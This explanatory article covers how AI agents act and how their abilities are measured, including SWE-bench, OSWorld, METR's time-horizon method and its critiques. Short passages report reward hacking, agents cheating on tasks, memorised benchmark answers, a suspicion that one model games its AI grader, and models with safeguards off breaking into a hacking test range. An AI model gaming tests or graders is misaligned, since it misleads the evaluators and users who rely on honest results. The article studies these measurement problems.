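# How limited are the actions of current AI systems, and how is the distance to more general systems measured?

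## What it means for an AI system to act, and three ways its action can be limited

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it can explain how to book a train ticket but can't book one. Since about 2022, developers have increasingly connected these models to software that carries out what the text requests, such as opening a file, running a program or pressing a button on a web page. The result is an agent, an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. Researchers disagree about how much agents can do, and how much more they would have to be able to do before anyone could fairly call them general. Part of the disagreement is about wording, since people who say that AI can only act in limited ways often mean different things.

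By late 2026, AI systems can act as well as talk. Agents fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test software, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. Two OpenAI models, running with their safeguards off, broke into it without human help in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). A setup error had given them more initial access than the testers intended, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, but they still had to find their own way through the network.

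### From text to action

Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, checks each new username against a pattern of allowed characters. A small bug in the pattern once let through names ending in an invisible line break. Suppose a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix this bug. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process that this request would start.

The software around the model first assembles a long text, the prompt, which contains a list of the tools the model can call, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user before running a command, the name of the current folder, and finally the user's request. The model then produces either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool. Here the first output would probably be a request to search the project's files for the username check. The software runs the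 search, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model, which now requests the file the search found.

The prompt now includes the file's text, where the fault is visible. The pattern ends in a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The model produces an edit that replaces the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text, and then requests a run of the project's tests. If a test fails, the error message is added to the prompt and the loop repeats. If all the tests pass, the model writes its closing message and control returns to the user.

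Text accumulates as the model works, while the model stays the same. Every model has a context window, a fixed limit on how much text it can take in at once. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it grows too long. Each shortening can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI therefore introduced notes that persist when the window fills and a way to search the older text.

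*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave an early formal statement of this loop. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and picks an action aₜ from a set A. It follows a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given the context cₜ, which is the record so far, (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). The paper's new step was to add to A the set L of everything that one can write in language. An action from L, called a thought, doesn't change the outside world or bring back an observation. It only adds to the context, where a plan or a note on progress can steer later actions. On a fact-checking test, an agent with thoughts reached 60.9% accuracy, against 58.9% for one that only acted. The gain was much larger in a text-based household game and a simulated web shop.

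### Action space and harness

The set A in that formula is the action space, which is everything a system is technically able to do, such as write text, run code, click, pay or move a robot arm. The agent that Yao and colleagues used to answer questions from Wikipedia had only three actions besides its thoughts: fetching the opening sentences of a named page, finding the next sentence containing a given phrase, and finishing with an answer. A tool that runs typed commands, as Codex has, makes the space far larger because it can run almost any program on the machine. Computer-use agents instead work through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, which lets them operate software designed only for people.

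The harness, which some authors call a scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that the model does the reasoning at each step, while the harness executes commands, collects their output and manages permissions. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The research organisation Epoch AI judges that on one popular coding test the harness determines the score as much as the model's ability does.

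### How testers score an agent

That coding test is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of 500 problems from real open-source projects, including the Django bug. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem comes with two kinds of tests. Some fail on the faulty code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, to check that the fix broke nothing else. The agent never sees these tests and earns credit only if all of them pass.

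This makes the bug a checkable task, meaning that a program can mark the result right or wrong. But the program's verdict can be wrong if its rule is flawed. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

Whether a task is checkable also affects how developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. This method favours checkable tasks because a program can reward huge numbers of attempts cheaply and consistently, whereas the results of a business strategy may take years to appear and are hard to trace to one decision. As one would expect from this, the experts consulted in autumn 2025 for AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current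 AI systems* saw expert-level performance in parts of mathematics and coding, and weaker performance where success is hard to verify.

A raw score means little without a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task. OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 computer-use tasks, many of which require work across several applications. People complete 72.4% of them, according to the tracking site gentic.news, so an agent that scored 75% would beat the human baseline and still fail a quarter of the tasks. The time people take to do a task can also serve as a baseline. It is used to define a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

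A benchmark is saturated when systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them, which can happen well short of 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions or checked for things missing from the task description. Those faulty problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%, so an agent that attempts every problem fairly has very little room to score above 80.9%.

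Some agents also had an unfair advantage because their training data contained the answers. Given only the reference number of the Django username bug, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too.

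### Means, permission and competence

The statement "AI can only act in limited ways" can mean three things. A system may lack the means to act, because its action space leaves out something the task needs. An agent without a bank account cannot pay a supplier, and a model without a robot body cannot carry a box, however good its plan. A system may also lack permission, because a person must approve the action or the developer has blocked it. Finally, it may lack competence, and get the task wrong even when it has the tools and permission it needs.

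An agent can look incompetent when it only lacks the means to do a task. Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the computations behind published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found faults in the benchmark, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the stored answer was 96.124991…. After repairs and a move to a less constrained harness, the same model scored 95%. The published figures do not separate the effect of the harness from that of the repairs, but the 42% understated what the model could do. A limit on computing budget can mislead in the same way. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual caps changed both the measured capability of agents and the difficulty of the tasks they solved.

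Hacking is the clearest case of a limit on permission. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses to write working demonstrations of how to exploit a software flaw, although the model is able to do so. With the safeguards off, it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Milder restrictions apply to everyday work. When an instruction is unclear and the user does not reply, OpenAI has the model go ahead on sensible assumptions but wait for an answer on consequential decisions. This rule reserves those decisions for the user and does not show whether the model would have decided well. Records of how agents are used can separately measure how much freedom people actually give them.

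An AI system can have the tools and permission to act but lack the competence. In October 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could see a screen, move a mouse and type, and no person had to approve its clicks inside OSWorld's test machines. It completed 14.9% of the tasks, according to the technology site Greverse. People with the same screen and keyboard completed 72.4%, so more tools or looser rules would have done little to help it.

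These limits are sometimes hard to tell apart. A better harness may supply a missing tool or compensate for a model's poor memory, and a test score doesn't show which. Still, the distinction matters when estimating how long a limit will last. A company can connect a payment tool in an afternoon and lift an approval rule by changing a setting, but neither step makes the model better at noticing its own mistakes.

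### From chat to computer use

The chat assistants that became popular at the end of 2022 produced text for a person to read, and the person took any action. Research agents such as the one in *ReAct* could already look things up but do little else. By early 2025 the leading developers had models that operated a computer through its screen, and that April OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex.

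These agents could do many single tasks well but still do poorly at whole jobs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, suggested that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing together longer sequences of actions than with the skill or knowledge needed for single steps. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Real agents do sometimes recover, as when a failed test sends a coding agent back to its edit, so this calculation overstates the problem. METR was describing the models of early 2025, which in its view could not reliably handle even the work of a remote assistant.

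Later models improved a great deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 28.0% of OSWorld's tasks in February 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.5% a year later, about the same share as people. The comparison is a little rough because the later scores come from a corrected edition, OSWorld-Verified. By August 2026 the leading agent completed 90.2% and Claude Fable 5, working from the screen alone, completed 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

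We can learn little about long chains of action from a benchmark in that state, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces its successor, notes that the original tasks were mostly short and narrow. The new version consists of 108 complete workflows, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives their median human working time as about 1.6 hours. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the portion that runs without internet access, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. That score includes partial credit, so the share of workflows the model fully completed may be much lower.

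Even in a workflow of this kind, the testers fix the end state beforehand. In open-ended action, the agent pursues a loosely stated goal over a long time without being given the steps, or sometimes even the test of success, in advance. Keeping a shop profitable for a year is open-ended in this sense, unlike repairing Django's username check. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* cautions that one evaluation of AI on work tasks covered only precisely specified, self-contained digital tasks, and that real work often involves more ambiguity and back-and-forth.

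## Software tasks measured by how long they take people

One agent's score on OSWorld can be almost the same as another's on its successor, although people need far longer to do the successor's tasks. In March 2025, METR proposed comparing models across tests like these on a single scale, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, at which an agent succeeds half the time.

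METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, and the chart has become well known outside the field. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says the chart helped inspire calls for a slowdown in AI development, including calls from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

### How METR computes a horizon

The first step is to build a set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of METR's original paper, describes 170 checkable tasks. Sixty-six take a person between one and thirty seconds; one example is picking out which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for the computer to run). Another 97 take between one minute and thirty hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A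 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

METR then pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of one times four), while an ordinary average would give two and a half. The first set required more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and used its researchers' estimates.

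Next, each model attempts every task about eight times, inside a harness. Some tasks produce a score instead of a pass or fail, so METR sets the passing threshold at human level. On the eight-hour research problems, for example, an agent passes if it matches the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. Staff also look for reward hacking, in which an agent earns points without doing the task as intended, and correct the scores of those runs.

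The result is a table of successes and failures, each with a human time attached. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. If t equals h, the difference of logarithms is zero and p is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The difference of logarithms depends only on the ratio of t to h, so moving from a one-hour task to a two-hour task lowers the odds of success by the same factor as moving from ten hours to twenty.

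The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. Rearranging the formula gives ln(p/(1−p)) = β ln(h/t). At 80% success, p/(1−p) is 4, so t = h/4^(1/β). If a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and, for illustration, a slope of β = 1, its 80% horizon is 27/4, or 6.75 hours. With this slope the curve simplifies to p = h/(h + t), so the model would succeed 90% of the time on three-hour tasks and a third of the time on 54-hour tasks.

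In practice, the slope β varies. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio is almost 11, which gives a β of about 0.6. With this flatter slope, the 27-hour model would have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours.

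The last step is to plot the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates. A straight line on this chart means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating any single model's horizon, so the method doesn't build in the exponential growth. They criticise other parts of the analysis but don't dispute the growth.

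### Three task sets, from 50 minutes to 27 hours

In the first results, from March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, about 50 minutes. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months between those two models. The revised paper added OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. o3 was above the long-run trend line, which suggested that progress had sped up.

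Kwa and colleagues read through some of the failed runs of two OpenAI models to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failed runs, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up on the task too early, though its failures were also on harder tasks. Over a long chain of steps, better recovery from mistakes could by itself lengthen the horizon considerably.

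By the end of 2025, METR had too few long tasks to measure Opus 4.5 precisely. Its first estimate for the model, the 4 hours 49 minutes above, had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit was so high because few tasks were long enough for the model to fail reliably, so the data gave little information about the task length at which its success rate fell. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote in a note for METR that he had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

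In January 2026, METR released a second version of its task set, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, software developed by AISI, but this changed the results only slightly. The new estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours.

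The new tasks also changed the measured trend, even though the models were the same. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

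The second set of tasks was adequate for only a few months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, the set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably.

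In May 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper end of METR's task set. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement on social media over its success at some tasks that take people roughly 16 hours. METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded with a third set of longer, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours (a little over three eight-hour working days) for public models on the new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

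With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows tenfold. The best horizon rose from 50 minutes in the first result to 27 hours in the latest, which is about five doublings in about twenty months, or roughly four months each. At the original seven-month pace, it would now be about six hours. This comparison mixes two different task sets, and the January revision showed how much that can matter, but the change of tasks would have to account for a fourfold difference to explain all of the speed-up.

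### What a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean

The horizon measures task difficulty by how long the work takes people, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work for 27 hours. According to METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write in one go what a person would write in several rounds, and they need to look up less.

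METR doesn't count a set of short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who wants to hand over a particular two-hour task therefore mainly needs to know what kind of task it is. Running the agent again would help only on the tasks with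 mixed results.

The horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs AI could automate. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job, even though eight hours is a full working day. Most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. Employees also know things about their company and its past decisions that a newcomer would have to learn. Nearly all of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

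In 2025, METR applied the method to other fields. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for computer use through screenshots were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models saw the screen poorly. Agents have since become much better at using computers this way, as the OSWorld scores show. The method may not work at all for some tasks. On one set of freelance coding jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should reflect the hours it takes, didn't predict whether a model would succeed.

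### Few long tasks, and few people to time them

METR accepts the scarcity of long tasks more readily than any other objection. According to its *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Adding long tasks to the set doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone also has to time people on them. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the second set, METR had human times for only five, and the other 26 lengths were estimates.

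METR replies in Kwa's note that the trend doesn't depend on getting each length right. The longest human time in the first set is about ten thousand times the shortest. The horizon doubled almost twelve times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and o3, at 110 minutes. If METR had overestimated the lengths of the long tasks by a factor of two, o3's real horizon would be 55 minutes. That would remove one of the about twelve doublings and raise the doubling time from seven months to about seven and a half.

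An independent check supports this. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), an analyst who writes on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and an error in the human times as large as the usual difference in speed between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

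This defence is weaker for the recent acceleration than for the long-run trend. Since March 2025 there have been only about five doublings, so a twofold error in the length of the longest tasks would remove a fifth of the growth. Kwa reports that Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, raised the same concern, that if METR consistently misjudges the length of long tasks, it may be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias the published data can't rule out.

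*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark data can perhaps show that one model is better than another but not how many times better, which raises the question of what a doubling means. METR uses human time as the unit, which works only if tasks that take people longer are also steadily harder for AI.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of the second set. They estimated how hard each task was for AI from the successes and failures of 26 models, then compared these estimates with human time. Difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the apparent progress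 from GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one of about 50, was in this easier range. The models of 2026 have horizons well above it.

### Whose working time?

Skilled people differ greatly in how quickly they work, and METR's testers don't represent all of them, since most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they were new to each task, and someone who already knows the code can do the same work in a small fraction of the time.

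Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the people who maintained the code on a small number of real problems from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them. The agents performed as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. If the same ratio held for the newest tasks, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work by someone who already knew the code. This conversion is rough because the ratio comes from a handful of problems in one organisation.

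METR advises readers to think of its testers as new hires or freelancers with little background knowledge. Kwa also concedes in the note that top engineers, such as those at the leading AI companies, would be faster, but argues that it matters most to treat every task the same way. This argument is a good defense of the trend, but the length of any single horizon is still open to interpretation.

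Other choices also raise or lower the measured horizon. METR uses the geometric mean for task lengths, and an ordinary average would make them about 25% longer. METR also ignores failed attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if a person gives up after six hours, the task would probably have taken them longer than that. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%, so on this point METR's method understates what the models can do.

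### Tidy tasks that forgive mistakes

In *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are too unlike real work to support the conclusions people draw from them. They come with clear instructions and everything the worker needs. An agent that breaks its program in a test can also undo the change and try again, since only the final result counts, while an employee who deletes a customer's records or sends the wrong figures to a regulator may not get a second attempt.

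Kwa and colleagues at METR scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether some resource is limited. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. They had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to find information that nobody had pointed them to. However, performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

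That result counters the claim that progress is confined to the tidiest tasks. It doesn't fully resolve Witkin's objection, because even METR's messiest tasks were scored automatically and came from the same collection. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when METR judged their output as a whole than when a program ran the tests. Code that passes every test can still need a lot of repair before anyone would want to use it.

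Data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI suggest that the difference is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, Naam uses these data to estimate the length of real tasks that models can do with 80% success. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

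Part of this difference may come from whose working time is measured. If the companies measure their tasks by how long their own experts take, METR's finding that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders would account for much of it. Dividing 33 by those numbers leaves a factor of roughly two to seven for messiness and everything else. Naam allows for experts being up to ten times faster and concludes that the rest is a real shortfall.

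The horizon can also understate what agents can do on tidy tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes agents writing a web browser or a C compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for the machine), work that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. Both projects are very well specified, since it is well known what a compiler should do and there are plenty of programs to test it on. How clearly a task is defined may therefore matter as much as its length, and a single horizon can't measure both.

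### Half the time is a low bar

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, objects to the 50% threshold. Few employers would keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. At the reliability most work requires, the chart would show much shorter horizons. Under the formula with the illustrative slope of 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about 16 minutes at 99%.

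METR agrees that a 50% success rate isn't enough for many uses. Kwa writes that tasks where errors are serious and hard to spot are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. A patient, for example, can't easily check a diagnosis. If a person can check the result quickly, as when a programmer runs the tests and throws away a bad attempt, an agent that succeeds half the time may already save a lot of work.

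METR uses 50% mainly because a limited number of tasks gives the most information in the middle of the curve. Kwa estimates that to measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Existing benchmarks are far from that standard. The audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults in about 16% of the problems.

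People don't meet such a standard on these tasks either. In the first set, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at tasks of a minute or more. Some failures had little to do with ability, so this rate isn't a fair measure of the testers' skill. But it would also be unfair to compare a 50% reliable agent with a 99% reliable professional.

Marcus's objection affects the level of the horizon more than its growth. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, against 207 days for the 50% horizon. The similar doubling times are weaker evidence than they look, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. A change in a model's results on very hard tasks can tilt the whole curve and move its 80% horizon, even if its results on easier tasks stay the same. This effect may partly explain Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

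### Training on the same kinds of task

Reinforcement learning works better on tasks whose results can be checked, and all of METR's tasks are of this kind. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up on several measures, starting around the 2024 release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But those measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

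METR keeps many of its tasks private, so models can't simply memorise the answers, as some did with SWE-bench Verified. But even without cheating, a company that trains a model on thousands of automatically scored programming exercises will improve it more on METR's exercises than on the rest of a programmer's job. The chart would then show real progress, but in the area where progress is fastest.

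METR has no complete answer to this. According to Kwa, a benchmark with automatic scoring would overstate real-world ability unless its tasks were more realistic than the ones the companies use for training, and the companies have far more money to spend on making tasks. He adds that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly builds tasks that current models fail but might manage in a year or two. This could favour the kinds of task that models are about to get better at.

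The November 2026 update therefore included some tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on these than on coding. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the change and wasn't surprised by the result, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

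## Work that cannot be checked automatically

No program can check whether a research project was the right one to choose. A scientist who picks one of five ideas may find out in a year or two how it went, but will never know how the other four would have gone. Such choices call for judgment, which in debates about AI means the ability to decide well when no test can quickly show which choice is right, or when people disagree about what the test should be. Some observers think current models are much weaker at this than at solving hard problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom.

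The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning favours tasks that can be checked automatically. An MIT Technology Review article, as summarised by Newsroom America, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a task that can't be.

A developer can still train a model on such work by having people or a second AI model grade it instead of a program. People grade slowly. An AI grader is fast, but the model in training then learns to produce whatever that grader scores highly, which may not be what a user wants. Mowshowitz sees signs of this in Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and seems very good at getting high scores from an AI grader. This is a commentator's impression, and we can't tell from it what OpenAI rewarded in training.

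Benchmarks have the same difficulty. In a passage Witkin quotes in Transformer, METR concedes that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". A model could therefore score very well on METR's software tasks without having much judgment.

### Code that passes the tests and still isn't good enough

Software is a convenient place to measure what automatic scoring misses, because a program can test code and an experienced developer can also read it. In 2025, METR found that agents do worse under holistic scoring, in which someone judges their work as a whole, than under automatic scoring.

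METR followed this with a larger study in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests.

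Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR mixed human-written changes into the review and used the acceptance rate for those changes as the standard. If maintainers accepted, say, 80% of the human-written changes and 40% of an agent's, the agent would count as reaching half the human standard. METR's figure of about one half already includes this correction. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the rejected share at between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

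According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality and others because they broke other parts of the program or failed at their main purpose. Better tests would have caught the code that didn't work, so only part of the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers is a matter of judgment.

METR doesn't call the result a fundamental limit on what the agents can do. The agents had no chance to read reviewers' comments and try again, as a human developer does when a change is turned down. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified also erred in the other direction, by rejecting correct code. OpenAI explains that developers often write such tests to confirm one particular fix.

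The agents in the maintainers' study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Later models write better code but still fall short when people assess whole pieces of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead its general AI capability index. These tasks differ from those in the maintainers' study, so comparing the two results can't show how much the gap has narrowed.

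### Designing a test for other AI systems

In code, a program can check part of the work. For its November 2026 update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a task in which a program can check almost nothing that matters. METR's researchers scored the designs.

Designing evaluations is close to METR's own daily work. A good evaluation must measure something worth knowing and be hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones without being impossible. The designer also has to foresee how an agent might cheat. An experienced colleague can often see that a proposal fails on one of these points, but it would be very hard to write a rule that catches every such failure.

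METR describes the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America's summary also reports that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both can be true if work can pass the bar without being useful. METR's own wording is the better guide to how the models are changing, because METR rates their work on a scale and compares it with that of models from a year earlier.

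That scale is coarse, though. "Borderline" could mean that a model produces a mediocre design every time, or that it produces a good one now and then among many poor ones. The second kind of model would be much more useful to someone who can sort through the results. The verdict also depends on what one organisation's staff think a good evaluation looks like.

### Scoring philosophical arguments

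The update included a second task on judgment, in which models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Their answers may seem impossible to mark, since philosophers have argued about free will for centuries without settling the question.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by asking models to judge arguments instead of conclusions. People who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can often agree that a particular objection to it is weak. The dataset contains short texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and ratings of the critiques by people with experience of such debates. A model reads a text and a critique and rates the critique, and the test measures how far its ratings are from the human ones.

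METR (2026) used this dataset as one of five tasks when it tested Opus 5.5 before the model's release. The argument-scoring task in the November update is probably the same task or a closely related one.

One of the texts presents an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of her beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this is mistaken because the premise is only about what she believes, which is an ordinary fact. A better critique is that the second premise includes a moral claim, since it implies, among other things, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

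Three human raters scored the mistaken critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised it for pointing out the hidden "ought". Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

The raters also score each critique on six narrower qualities. Centrality is how important the attacked point is to the text, and strength is how well the attack succeeds. The others are clarity, correctness, "dead weight" (how much of the critique is beside the point) and whether it sticks to a single issue. The model's error on one critique is then

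error = 0.5·|Δoverall| + 0.2·|Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1·|Δclarity| + 0.1·|Δcorrectness| + 0.05·|Δdead weight| + 0.05·|Δsingle issue|

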